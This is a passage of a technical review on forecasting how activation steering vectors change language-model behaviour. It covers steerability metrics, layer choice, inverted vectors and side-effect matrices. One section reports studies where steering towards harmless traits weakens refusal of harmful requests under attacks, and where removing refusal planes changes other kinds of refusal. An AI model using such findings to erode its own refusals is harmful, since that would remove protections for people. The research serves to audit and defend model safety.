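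The seven kinds of prompt often produced very different vectors for the same dataset (cosines from 0.07 to 0.86), but the vectors performed similarly. A low cosine between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that their effects will differ. Vectors built from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples were nearly identical (cosines above 0.99), so more training data would not have helped much, and the variation between inputs didn't come from noise in the vector.

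Two findings by Tan and colleagues can help a forecaster before any steering. Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, so results from one model are a rough guide to another. When they added system or user prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, steerability in the changed setting correlated with steerability in the original one (Spearman correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen). Vectors carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, which one can check by comparing m(0). This is a limitation because people mostly want to steer models towards behaviour they don't already show.

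### What the training examples reveal

One of the checks described earlier compares the activation difference for each training example with the average difference. Braun and colleagues tested whether this agreement predicts steerability. In the six most steerable datasets, the individual differences pointed in roughly the same direction as the steering vector. In the six least steerable ones they were scattered, and some were perpendicular to it. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Including each example in the average raises its cosine with that average, but with 250 examples even mutually perpendicular differences would have a cosine of only 0.06.

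The other predictor is how well the vector separates the examples that show the behaviour from those that do not. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, places each activation a on the line through the two group averages:

κ(a) = 2(a − μ)·v / ‖v‖²

where μ is the midpoint between the averages. The average positive example is at κ = 1 and the average negative one at κ = −1. Suppose the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then v = (2, 0) and μ = (2, 1), and an activation of (2.5, 4) has κ = 0.5. The discriminability index d′ divides the distance between the groups by their typical spread:

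d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √(½(var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻)))

On the training examples the numerator is always 2, so d′ depends only on the spread. It is 4 if both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1 if both have a standard deviation of 2. If the positions are normally distributed, 2% of the examples lie on the wrong side of the midpoint in the first case and 31% in the second.

Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. The two predictors correlate with each other, so they aren't independent evidence. Both need almost no extra computation, because they use only activations the editor has already recorded to build the vector.

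Separation may matter because no single steering strength suits all inputs when their κ values are widely spread. By the formula for κ, adding αv raises κ by exactly 2α for every input. A strength of 1 therefore moves a typical negative example from −1 to 1, but it moves an input at −3 only to −1, the average for negative examples. That input needs a strength of 2 to reach the positive average.

This explains weak effects but not reversed ones, since κ rises for every input. A reversal must come from later layers or from parts of the vector unrelated to the behaviour. Braun attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a single direction represents poorly, which would include the curved and mixed concepts discussed earlier.

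A low d′ can also mean that v is the wrong direction, even though a good one exists for the behaviour. The thesis illustrates a case where the two groups overlap along v but another straight boundary separates them well. A forecaster can check for this by fitting a linear classifier and computing d′ along its direction. If that value is much higher, the behaviour is linearly readable and a different vector may be worth trying, though it would have to be tested separately.

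The evidence for both predictors consists of correlations across 36 multiple-choice datasets, at one layer of one model from 2023. It supports ranking behaviours by how steerable they are, but not predicting which inputs within a dataset steering will fail on.

### Choosing a layer

Since d′ can be computed at every layer, it might also show which layer to steer. *Predictable Steering* (Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues) found that d′ identified the best layer for five multiple-choice behaviours in Gemma 2 9B. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a fuller study by the same group, covers three models. Trying 22 layers at five strengths each takes 110 steered runs per behaviour, while trying only the layer with the highest d′ takes five and trying the top three takes 15.

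Steering at the top-ranked layer gave a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer, and the best of the top three gave 97%. In some cases, though, the top-ranked layer was a poor choice. The table shows the share of the available improvement it achieved, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Behaviour | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for immediate rewards | 100% | 56% | 97% |
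| Corrigibility | 83% | 100% | 79% |
| Hallucination | 63% | 27% | 53% |
| Survival instinct | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Sycophancy | 92% | Worse than no steering | 100% |

The failure on sycophancy is minor. Accuracy fell from 86% to 82%, or two questions in a test set of 50, and the best layer reached only 88%. The shortfall on hallucination is more serious because it appears in all three models. In Llama, the chosen layer reached 48%, while the best layer reached 80%. Trying the top three layers raised the result to 66%, so the extra ten runs are worth making.

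Using a fixed layer may work nearly as well as choosing one by d′. Tan and colleagues found that the best layer hardly changed from one dataset to another, and they used the same one throughout for each model. Before relying on d′, a forecaster should check that it gives better results than the layer that usually works in that model.

Billa uses a different score to choose the layer. The method applies the model's unembedding matrix to each layer's activations, as if that layer were the last, and measures how readily the right answer can be read from the result. Across five models, ranking layers by this score correlated with ranking them by steering effect at 0.63 to 0.92. In a demonstration on two small models, steering at the recommended layer changed the completions, while steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect. But the score only works when the right answer is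 a single known token. Hundia and colleagues point out that behaviours such as sycophancy have no such token, whereas d′ needs only contrasting examples.

Layer selection by d′ also worked for free text. Hundia and colleagues had each model write answers under opposite instructions and built vectors from 128 pairs of full answers. They took the activations from the whole answer, its last token or the last token of the prompt. The top three layers by d′ gave a median of 90% to 100% of the best improvement, depending on this choice.

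In multiple-choice tests with a high d′, the position κ of the generated token indicated whether steering had worked on that input. This did not carry over to free text, where the relationship between κ and success changed with the behaviour, the model and the tokens used to build the vector. Even where the relationship holds, κ is more useful for scoring results than for forecasting them, because the generated token comes from the steered run and, in a multiple-choice test, is already the answer.

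### Vectors that detect a concept but suppress it

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found vectors that separate a concept well but consistently suppress it when added, so good separation does not guarantee that a vector pushes in the intended direction. They mainly steered the outputs of individual attention heads, each of which produces its own short vector. Inference-time intervention, a well-known method, also steers head outputs, and it chooses the heads that best separate positive from negative examples.

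For each head, Torop and colleagues computed the difference of means and the AUROC with which it separated the examples. They steered the heads that passed a threshold (0.85 for most concepts) at more than 40 strengths, excluding strengths that degraded the answers. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.97, yet the average wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the strength increased. If positions along the vector are normally distributed, this AUROC corresponds to a d′ of about 2.7, so d′ would not have predicted the failure either.

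These inverted vectors have the wrong average effect, whereas an anti-steerable input is an exception to a vector's average effect. An inverted vector is easy to correct once identified, because subtracting it promotes the concept.

Torop and colleagues counted the vectors that had a strong and consistent effect in Gemma 3 12B. The table totals the results for five concepts, both for whole-layer outputs, where most researchers steer, and for individual heads. The size of an effect is the difference between the highest score on one side of zero steering strength and the lowest score on the other.

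| | Attention heads | Layer outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors that separated the examples well | 529 | 91 |
| Promoted the concept, effect of at least 0.1 | 95 | 13 |
| Suppressed the concept, effect of at least 0.1 | 85 | 4 |
| Promoted the concept, effect of at least 0.5 | 32 | 8 |
| Suppressed the concept, effect of at least 0.5 | 21 | 0 |

Inverted vectors were almost as common as normal ones among heads, but they were rare and weak in layer outputs, where their largest effect was 0.25. Inversion is therefore much less of a concern when adding a vector to the residual stream than when steering individual heads.

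The table also shows that most vectors with good separation had no strong and consistent effect in either direction. This was true of 349 of the 529 heads and 74 of the 91 layer outputs. These results are compatible with using d′ to compare layers, but passing a fixed separation threshold is not enough to forecast that a vector will work.

Torop and colleagues do not explain what causes the inversion. Some heads may respond to a concept by adding something that counteracts it. Such a head's output would separate the examples well, but adding more of it would suppress the concept. Ahmad and colleagues found many components with this opposing role when they varied a true-or-false signal. Such heads would also explain why inversion is rarer in layer outputs, where their contribution is only one part of a sum.

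One warning sign appears in the later heads. Torop and colleagues steer a head while the model reads a question, then look at later heads that also separate the concept well. For each of these, they measure

response(α) = average change in the projection onto the later head's own concept vector / standard deviation of that projection without steering

If the projection normally has a standard deviation of 2 and steering at strength 5 lowers the projection by 1, the response is −0.5 standard deviations, or −0.1 per unit of strength. This slope is fitted over a range of strengths and averaged over the later heads. A negative average means that the later heads respond as if the concept were absent, so the vector is probably inverted.

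This score distinguished 45 inverted vectors from 45 normal ones with an AUROC of 0.91. Checking only whether the score was negative classified 82% of them correctly. Among the 36 vectors with the clearest effects, the AUROC was 0.99. But the test used the three strongest inverted and the three strongest normal vectors for each model and concept. Most heads are neither, and the score may be less reliable for them.

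Computing the score requires steered passes over the prompts but no generated text. For 128 heads and 21 strengths, Torop and colleagues estimate that this takes 2.6 hours of GPU time, while generating answers would take 127 hours, plus about $166 for automated scoring. For multiple-choice questions, the gradient of the logit difference may take even less compute. One backward pass gives the gradient at every head, and a negative dot product between that gradient and the head's steering vector predicts inversion. This method applies only to small strengths, but the sign of the effect is often enough.

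Reversing the flagged heads improved inference-time intervention in 27 of 30 tests on free text. In one case, where the aim was to make Gemma refuse more often, the unsteered model scored 2.45 on a scale from 1 to 4, and ordinary steering hardly changed this (2.48). Leaving out the flagged heads raised the score to 2.73, and reversing them raised it to 3.18. Reversing the heads helped more than leaving them out, which is good evidence that many of them were inverted.

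### The range of strengths that works

Steering can be too weak or too strong when a model generates free text. Fan and colleagues examined the range of strengths between these extremes by generating 1.4 million answers with models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They tried 45 strengths for difference-of-means vectors and 18 for vectors from a trained classifier. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered. On a sample of 600, its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

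As strength increased, under-steering became less common and over-steering more common, so the success rate rose and then fell. Averaged over all strengths, the success rate was 11% to 23%, depending on the model and the kind of vector. The chance of success at a well-chosen strength can be higher than this average. If every prompt worked at exactly 9 of the 45 strengths, the average would be 20%, although steering could succeed on every prompt with the right strength for each.

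The average shows how easily a guessed strength can miss the working range. That range was narrow for some concepts and broad for others, and its position varied more between concepts than between prompts. Tuning one strength for each concept is therefore a reasonable start, but a strength tuned for a different concept may be far off. *Look Before You Steer* addresses the related problem of forecasting the minimum strength for sparse-autoencoder features.

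Surface features, such as "exactly three bullet points" or "begins with 'Let me'", were the hardest to steer, with success in 7% to 15% of cases. The rate was 13% to 30% for features of style and argument, such as warnings or a formal tone, and 13% to 27% for personas and topics. Fan and colleagues suggest that linear vectors capture surface features less well. Steering may also fail because it pushes equally at every token, while many of these formats require something to happen once or a fixed number of times. In one of the paper's examples, a model steered towards using emojis fills its answer with them.

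### Reading the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues use a classifier to stop steered runs early. It predicts which of the three outcomes a run will have by comparing steered and unsteered activations on the same first few tokens, so any difference comes from the steering vector. The classifier uses the size and direction of these differences at seven layers, how they change over those tokens, the steering strength and the vector's length.

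The table gives the macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, for difference-of-means vectors. One set of results uses only the steering strength and the vector's length, which are known before steering. Another uses only the sizes and directions of the activation differences.

| Model | Known concepts, strength and length | Known concepts, all measurements | New concepts, strength and length | New concepts, activation differences | New concepts, all measurements |
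|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

For concepts that appeared in training, strength and length forecast success fairly well, and in Llama the short run adds almost nothing. For new concepts, the full set of measurements improves the score by 8 to 17 points. The activation differences alone do as well as the full set or slightly better, at about 0.72, probably because the best strength for one concept is a poor guide to the best strength for another.

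The first two tokens accounted for more than 75% of the classifier's reliance on its measurements, so an even shorter run might be enough. The direction of the activation difference mattered more than its size, particularly how closely the difference at later layers still pointed along the steering vector. A simpler classifier that used a single steered activation could match these results on known concepts if the layer and token were well chosen, but it lost roughly 9 to 13 points on new concepts.

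Successful steering was the hardest outcome to recognise. The classifier identified 87% to 93% of over-steered answers and 68% to 77% of under-steered ones, but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successes as under-steered. Raising the strength whenever the forecast is "under-steered" will therefore sometimes spoil a setting that already works, so it is riskier than lowering the strength when the forecast is "over-steered".

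The classifier is most useful for deciding which steering strengths to try first. In practice it saves less than the earlier comparison with an exhaustive search suggests, because few people search exhaustively. It needed about 40% as many tokens as trying strengths from weakest to strongest and stopping at the first success. The method still has to generate and judge full answers, for up to 20 candidate strengths per prompt, until one succeeds.

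Each forecast requires a short steered run, and training the classifier requires a large collection of steered answers with known outcomes. Fan and colleagues note that their results, which come from three small models and two kinds of vector, may not hold in other settings.

### Entropy and divergence during generation

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of successful steering in the model's probabilities. One is the branching factor, the exponential of the entropy of the next-token distribution. It is 4 when four tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, and 1 when one token is certain. Steering that makes the model repeat itself should lower the branching factor.

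A high branching factor can also mean that the model is choosing almost at random. To tell the difference, Jafari and colleagues use the unembedding matrix to turn the steering vector into a distribution over words. They then use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, to check whether steering moves the model's own distribution towards the vector's. Two runs that steered Gemma 2 9B towards Christianity had nearly identical branching factors, but one scored 0.22 and the other 0.11. Only the better run showed a clear shift towards the vector's distribution. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the two indicators disagree.

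In a broader test, a regression model trained on 1,152 combinations of model, concept, strength and steering method predicted the product of two scores from a language-model judge, one for the concept and one for coherence. Every combination used the prompt "I think". The predictions explained 47% of the variance with one judge and 54% with another. With the first judge, the typical error was 0.073, compared with about 0.10 for always guessing the average.

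Some of that accuracy may come from the steering strength, which was one of the predictor's inputs. Fan and colleagues showed how well strength alone can predict the outcome when the concepts are familiar, and this study used only nine concepts. Comparing the predictor with one given only the strength and the concept would show how much accuracy entropy and divergence add.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that these signals can predict success before the full text exists. Their test doesn't support this, because the measurements summarise all 30 tokens of each text. As tested, the method replaces the judge but still requires the steered run. Replacing the judge could still be worthwhile, since judges use different scales. The two in this study mostly agreed on which answers were better (a Pearson correlation of 0.84), but their average scores were 0.22 and 0.40, so a fixed threshold for success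 would give very different results depending on the judge.

Another of their measurements might allow an earlier forecast. The highest attention weight in the layer just after the steered one correlated with coherence at 0.71 and 0.72 for the two judges, and fell sharply when steering disrupted the text. Later layers showed no comparable correlation. A forecaster could measure this weight in a single steered pass over the prompt, before generating any text, but would first need to check that the correlation holds during that pass. They would also need to check that it holds among runs steered at equal strength, because stronger steering could lower both the weight and coherence even if the weight doesn't predict coherence at a given strength.

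## Forecasting how steering one behaviour changes others

A steering vector that produces the intended behaviour may also change others. A vector for shorter answers, for instance, can make a model give fewer examples. Forecasting these side effects requires estimating how much each other behaviour will change and in which direction. Ong and colleagues tested forecasts of both size and direction against thousands of measured side effects.

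### The side-effect matrix

Their list of 67 behaviours includes asking clarifying questions, using analogies, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour they built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, and used the vector only if it significantly changed that behaviour. This left 52 vectors for Gemma 3 4B, 52 for Gemma 3 12B and 47 for Qwen2.5 7B. They measured all 67 behaviours, including those their vectors could not steer.

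The results form a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. To fill in a row, Ong and colleagues steered the model on 96 prompts from six settings, such as coding and emotional support. They used five strengths and generated four answers at each. Another language model scored every answer for every behaviour, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased, and averaged the slopes:

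Mᵢⱼ = average over prompts of (change in the score for behaviour j per unit of strength of vᵢ)

Each vector was tested over the widest range of strengths that kept the text coherent. This range differed between vectors, so each side effect was calculated as the slope (the change in score per unit of strength) multiplied by the width of the range. If the score for empathy rises by 10 points per unit of strength and the range runs from −0.02 to 0.02, the side effect is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 points. This is the difference between steering fully against a behaviour and steering fully towards it, so steering fully in one direction from the unsteered model should have about half the effect.

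After correction for the number of tests, each steered behaviour had about 22 to 33 significant side effects (the 33% to 50% of pairs mentioned earlier). The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma 3 4B was a 1.09-point increase in initiative from steering towards clear explanations of policy. In a small control test, a random vector moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so general disturbance does not explain the effects.

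A matrix like this describes one version of one model. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) steered Qwen3.5 9B towards one behaviour and checked for another. The second behaviour never appeared in the original model at any layer or strength tested, but it did after fine-tuning. Forecasters should therefore redo their predictions after every round of training.

### Elaborate and terse answers

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each of the three matrices. It runs from behaviours that make answers more elaborate, such as initiative, giving examples and building up an explanation in steps, to minimal answers and punchy copy. Steering towards a behaviour at one end tends to promote its neighbours and suppress the behaviours at the other.

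The scoring model's possible preference for long answers doesn't explain most of the side effects, since a model of them based on answer length explained at most 19% of the variance. Overlapping definitions of the behaviours don't explain the pattern either, because when Ong and colleagues scored unsteered answers for the same 67 behaviours, the main pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance.

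A forecaster could therefore predict much about side effects by asking whether a vector makes answers more elaborate. But a few large effects dominate the variance, and for about half of the significant side effects, most of the effect remains after this pattern is removed. In the Gemma models, the pattern also accounts for a smaller share of the effects on safety behaviours than of the effects overall, so a forecast based on elaboration alone would be less reliable for those behaviours, where mistakes could matter most.

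### Why similarity is not enough

Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness makes it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. A stricter test, which required both effects in a pair to hold up together, confirmed all 39 opposite-sign pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 89 of 90 in Gemma 3 12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

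The usual check before steering is the cosine between two behaviours' steering vectors. A cosine is symmetric, so it gives the same forecast for how steering behaviour i changes behaviour j as for how steering j changes i. If those two effects have opposite signs, one of the forecasts must be wrong. The same is true of any other symmetric measure of similarity.

Ong and colleagues fitted a line to predict side effects from the cosine between vectors, using some behaviours, and tested it on the others. The raw cosine explained 6% of the variance in Gemma 3 4B, 1% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Qwen. Of the several variants they tried, whitening the vectors first worked best in the Gemma models, explaining 22% in the 4B and 23% in the 12B, but none beat the raw cosine in Qwen. A forecaster can't know which variant to use without measuring the side effects.

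Asymmetry explains only part of this failure. If the two effects have opposite signs in 26% of pairs, a perfect symmetric score would still get 87% of all signs right. No symmetric score can capture the antisymmetric part of each matrix, but that part makes up only 35% to 41% of the total squared size, and some of it is noise. An ideal symmetric score could therefore account for roughly 60% of the total, far more than the cosine does. Comparing two steering vectors must also miss something else, such as how later layers transform the added vector or which directions the measured behaviour depends on.

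### Probes and a propagation map

The method that Ong and colleagues propose uses different vectors for the steered behaviour and the measured one. The steering vector vᵢ represents what the edit adds. A probe rⱼ represents how to recognise behaviour j, and comes from a linear regression that predicts the behaviour's score from the activations four or five layers after the edit. Between the two is a matrix W, the propagation map, which predicts the activations at the later layer from those at the steered layer. The forecast is

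side effect of steering i on j ∝ (W vᵢ)·rⱼ

A positive result means that steering should promote behaviour j, and a negative result means that steering should suppress it. Fitting the probes and the map took between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model, which is 1% to 2% of the number of steered answers used for the full matrix.

The forecast effect of steering A on B can have the opposite sign to that of steering B on A. Suppose the steering vectors are v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), and the probes are r_A = (1, −1) and r_B = (1, 0). If W leaves every vector unchanged, the forecast effect of steering A on B is (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1.0, and that of steering B on A is (0.6 × 1) − (0.8 × 1) = −0.2. If W instead halves the second coordinate, v_B reaches the later layer as (0.6, 0.4), and its forecast effect on A becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

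| | Cosine | Forecast, W leaves vectors unchanged | Forecast, W halves the second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer A, measure B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Steer B, measure A | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The probes make the forecast asymmetric, and the map can change its sign. The cosine is 0.6 throughout.

W resembles an average Jacobian between the two layers, but it is fitted by regression, so it reflects which activations occur together in ordinary text. If formal wording and caution usually appear together, W may forecast that adding formality increases caution, even if neither causes the other in the model. The regression also uses a strong penalty, so W maps directions in which ordinary activations hardly vary almost to zero, although the model itself may carry a vector in such a direction to the later layer nearly unchanged.

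### How accurate the forecasts are

Ong and colleagues tested the method by comparing the forecast and measured rankings of side effects, leaving out one behaviour at a time when choosing settings. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average Spearman correlation for a new steered behaviour, and the second is the average for a new measured behaviour. The last row estimates the highest correlation possible given measurement noise.

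| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.23 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.21 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.34 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.35 / 0.37 |
| Limit set by noise | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.89 |

The full method does better than the raw cosine in all six comparisons but falls far short of the limit. The results also cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise well in unsteered text. On all 67, the correlations fall to between 0.16 and 0.30, though a forecaster can see in advance which behaviours have poor probes.

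The signs of the largest forecasts are more reliable than the ranking as a whole. Among the top tenth of forecasts by size, 68% to 78% had the right sign, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The raw cosine got 66% to 75% of the signs right among its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods is too small to distinguish from chance. The probe's clearer advantage over the cosine is that it needs only ordinary text and can forecast effects on behaviours that have no working steering vector.

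When a side effect was in the largest tenth both as forecast and in fact, the forecast had the right sign in 90% to 97% of cases. But the largest tenth of forecasts included only 18% to 23% of the largest tenth of actual effects. A large forecast is therefore a good reason to test a behaviour, but skipping behaviours with smaller forecasts would miss most of the large side effects.

Most of the error seems to come from the probes. Ong and colleagues also ran the steered models and applied the same probes to the real change in activations, which removes any error in W, but the correlations were still only 0.27 to 0.45. Refitting the probes to the measured effects of other steering vectors raised the correlation for new steered behaviours to between 0.65 and 0.70. Probes that work on natural text are apparently inaccurate on steered activations, and fixing this requires steering data.

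All of these figures depend on the scoring model, which supplied both the training scores for the probes and the measured side effects. If it wrongly scores long answers as expert ones, the probes will learn the same error and the forecast will look better than it is. A second scoring model mostly agreed with the first. One of the researchers served as a human rater, and their ratings met the study's standard for agreement on only 4 of the 15 behaviours checked.

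### Forecasting the size of side effects

Some behaviours change under almost any steering vector. Differences between the measured behaviours explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, while differences between the steered behaviours explained only 5% to 15%. The average size of a behaviour's changes under other vectors is therefore a good forecast of how much it will change under a new one. When Ong and colleagues used this average to pick five behaviours to check for each vector, 42% to 54% of the picks had side effects in the largest tenth, compared with 25% to 34% for the propagation method.

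The average has to come from earlier steering experiments on the same model, so it can't replace the propagation method before any steering has taken place. Auditors also can't use it to predict which way a new vector will move a behaviour that some vectors promote and others suppress. The two forecasts are more useful together, because the average shows which behaviours to check and the propagation method suggests whether each will increase or decrease.

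A third quantity, the length of Wvᵢ, forecasts how disruptive a vector will be overall. In the example where W halves the second coordinate, this length is 1 for v_A and 0.72 for v_B, so v_A should be more disruptive. Across real vectors, its correlation with the average size of all side effects was 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 in the three models. The most disruptive vectors had narrower ranges of strength. Adjusting for this lowered the correlations to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer clearly different from zero.

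### Overlap with a refusal direction

People who steer a model for a harmless purpose often want to know whether it will still refuse harmful requests. A common check is the cosine similarity between the steering vector and a refusal direction, which is usually the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. A vector that points against this direction should weaken refusal. Two studies give conflicting evidence on whether this check works.

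In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that the cosine similarity between a steering vector and a model's refusal direction predicts how steering affects safety. They steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits with no explicit link to refusal, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests under simple attacks. For the attack with the clearest effects, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variance in the safety effect in five models, but only 2% in the smallest model. The reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, so a few extreme vectors could have produced much of the fit.

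Ong and colleagues tested about fifty vectors per model and found correlations of −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 between the cosine and the measured effect on refusal. A useful check would need a clearly positive correlation, but their confidence intervals rule out anything above 0.19. But the two studies measured different outcomes. Ong and colleagues scored how strictly the models treated borderline requests, many of them harmless, without any attack. The cosine may forecast resistance to attacks but not ordinary caution. Until someone tests both outcomes with the same vectors, a low cosine is not evidence that a vector is safe.

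Li and colleagues also tested whether the overlap causes the damage, by removing each vector's component along the refusal direction:

v′ = v − (v·r̂)r̂

where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. On average, this reduced the change in the attacks' success rate by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. If the overlap explains 85% of the differences between vectors, one might expect its removal to do much more. But a good predictor need not be the main cause. Suppose r̂ = (1, 0), v = (0.6, 0.8), and refusal actually depends on activations through the slope g = (1, 3). The vector changes refusal by 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0. Removing its component along r̂ leaves (0, 0.8), which still changes refusal by 2.4, a reduction of just 20%.

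Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers restore the removed component. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) supports the first explanation, since even sets of five directions did not fully capture refusal in general contexts. Checking more directions may therefore help, but the check would still be incomplete.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, represented each of five kinds of refusal, such as refusing copyright violations or deceptive requests, by a plane instead of a line. They removed one plane from the activations and measured how the model's preference for refusing changed on the other kinds of request. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average effect on the other kinds was 91% to 96% as large as the effect on the targeted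 kind. The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the plane for deceptive requests strongly affected refusal of sexual and harmful requests, but removing the planes for those requests had little effect on refusal of deceptive ones.

The overlap between two planes poorly predicted the size of these effects, with a correlation of about 0.35 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B. A third large model showed a different pattern. Effects were largest when the planes overlapped and the removed plane also lay close to the directions that separate refusing from complying. The method may partly explain this. Sharma and colleagues measured overlap after taking out the directions common to all refusal decisions, but the planes they removed from the model still contained those directions. Removing a common refusal direction should affect every kind of refusal, even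 if the planes otherwise overlap little.

The propagation method also forecasts changes in safety behaviours poorly. Its average correlation on four core safety behaviours was 0.18 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.23 in Qwen. This was better than forecasting from each behaviour's average reaction (0.04 and 0.10), but too low to justify using a vector without testing it.

### Making steering vectors perpendicular

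If overlap between vectors causes side effects, removing the overlap should prevent them. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested this in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* with vectors for five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They made the vectors perpendicular to one another, steered two 8-billion-parameter models towards and against each trait, and compared the two sets of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average size of the effects across the five traits.

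| Model | Vectors | Effect on the intended trait | Largest effect on another trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Perpendicular | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral 8B | Original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral 8B | Perpendicular | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The largest side effect stayed about as large as the intended effect. The maximum difference on this scale is 4, so the steering may have been strong enough to hide moderate improvements. Fluency was also lower than in the researchers' earlier work with unadjusted vectors. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that requiring all the trait vectors to be perpendicular substantially weakened the steering effect.

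The two-dimensional example shows why the adjustment can fail. Making v_B perpendicular to v_A changes it from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). With W leaving vectors unchanged, the forecast effect on A grows from −0.2 to −1.0, and the intended effect on B falls from 0.6 to zero. This happens because the forecast effect on A depends on the probe r_A, not on v_A. Removing the component of v_B along r_A instead gives (0.7, 0.7), which has no forecast effect on A and an effect of 0.7 on B.

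For a general W, the vector must be perpendicular to Wᵀrⱼ, the probe mapped back to the steered layer. This removes only the forecast side effect, and because the forecasts are imprecise, much of the actual side effect may remain.

The cosine between two steering vectors also depends on the layer at which it is measured. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the same pair could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. The cosine does give the right forecast in some cases. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness were positively correlated, and steering towards nervousness also increased carelessness. The increase was 18% as large as the increase in nervousness, though this was only one pair of traits.

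Steering one behaviour sometimes changes another because the training examples don't separate the two. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy, but hardly any of its training examples were warm without being sycophantic. Adjusting the vectors can't reliably recover a distinction that is missing from the data. A forecaster can check for this before steering by plotting the training activations along both vectors and looking for an empty quadrant.

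Vectors that will be used together can also be fitted in sequence. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) fits each trait's vector on a model that the earlier vectors are already steering. It reports less interference and more coherent text than adding separately fitted vectors. Because each new vector is fitted to the model's behaviour under the earlier ones, it may no longer suit the model if someone turns one of them off.

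### Avoiding directions that the model uses most

A different approach is to limit the total disturbance without naming the behaviours to protect. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage from moving an activation from h to x as

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. Movement counts for more in directions where ordinary activations are large. Their method, COAST, finds the x with the least damage among those that have the same length as h and a chosen cosine with the steering direction.

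Without the condition on length, the best change is proportional to Σ⁻¹d, where d is the steering direction. Suppose Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and d = (0.6, 0.8). Adding d moves the activation by 1 along d and causes damage of 4 × 0.36 + 0.64 = 2.08. Adding about (0.21, 1.10), a multiple of Σ⁻¹d, moves it equally far along d but causes damage of only 1.37. ROME uses its matrix C in the same way.

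In Qwen2.5 14B, this measure of damage had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. But the correlation was calculated across different steering strengths, and almost any measure of how far the activations moved would rise with strength as accuracy fell. A better test of Σ is to compare COAST with a plain rotation towards d, which also preserves length but treats all directions alike. Across four models, the two methods differed by at most 0.33 percentage points in average accuracy and about 2 points in steering success. Most of COAST's advantage over adding a vector therefore seems to come from preserving the activation's length.

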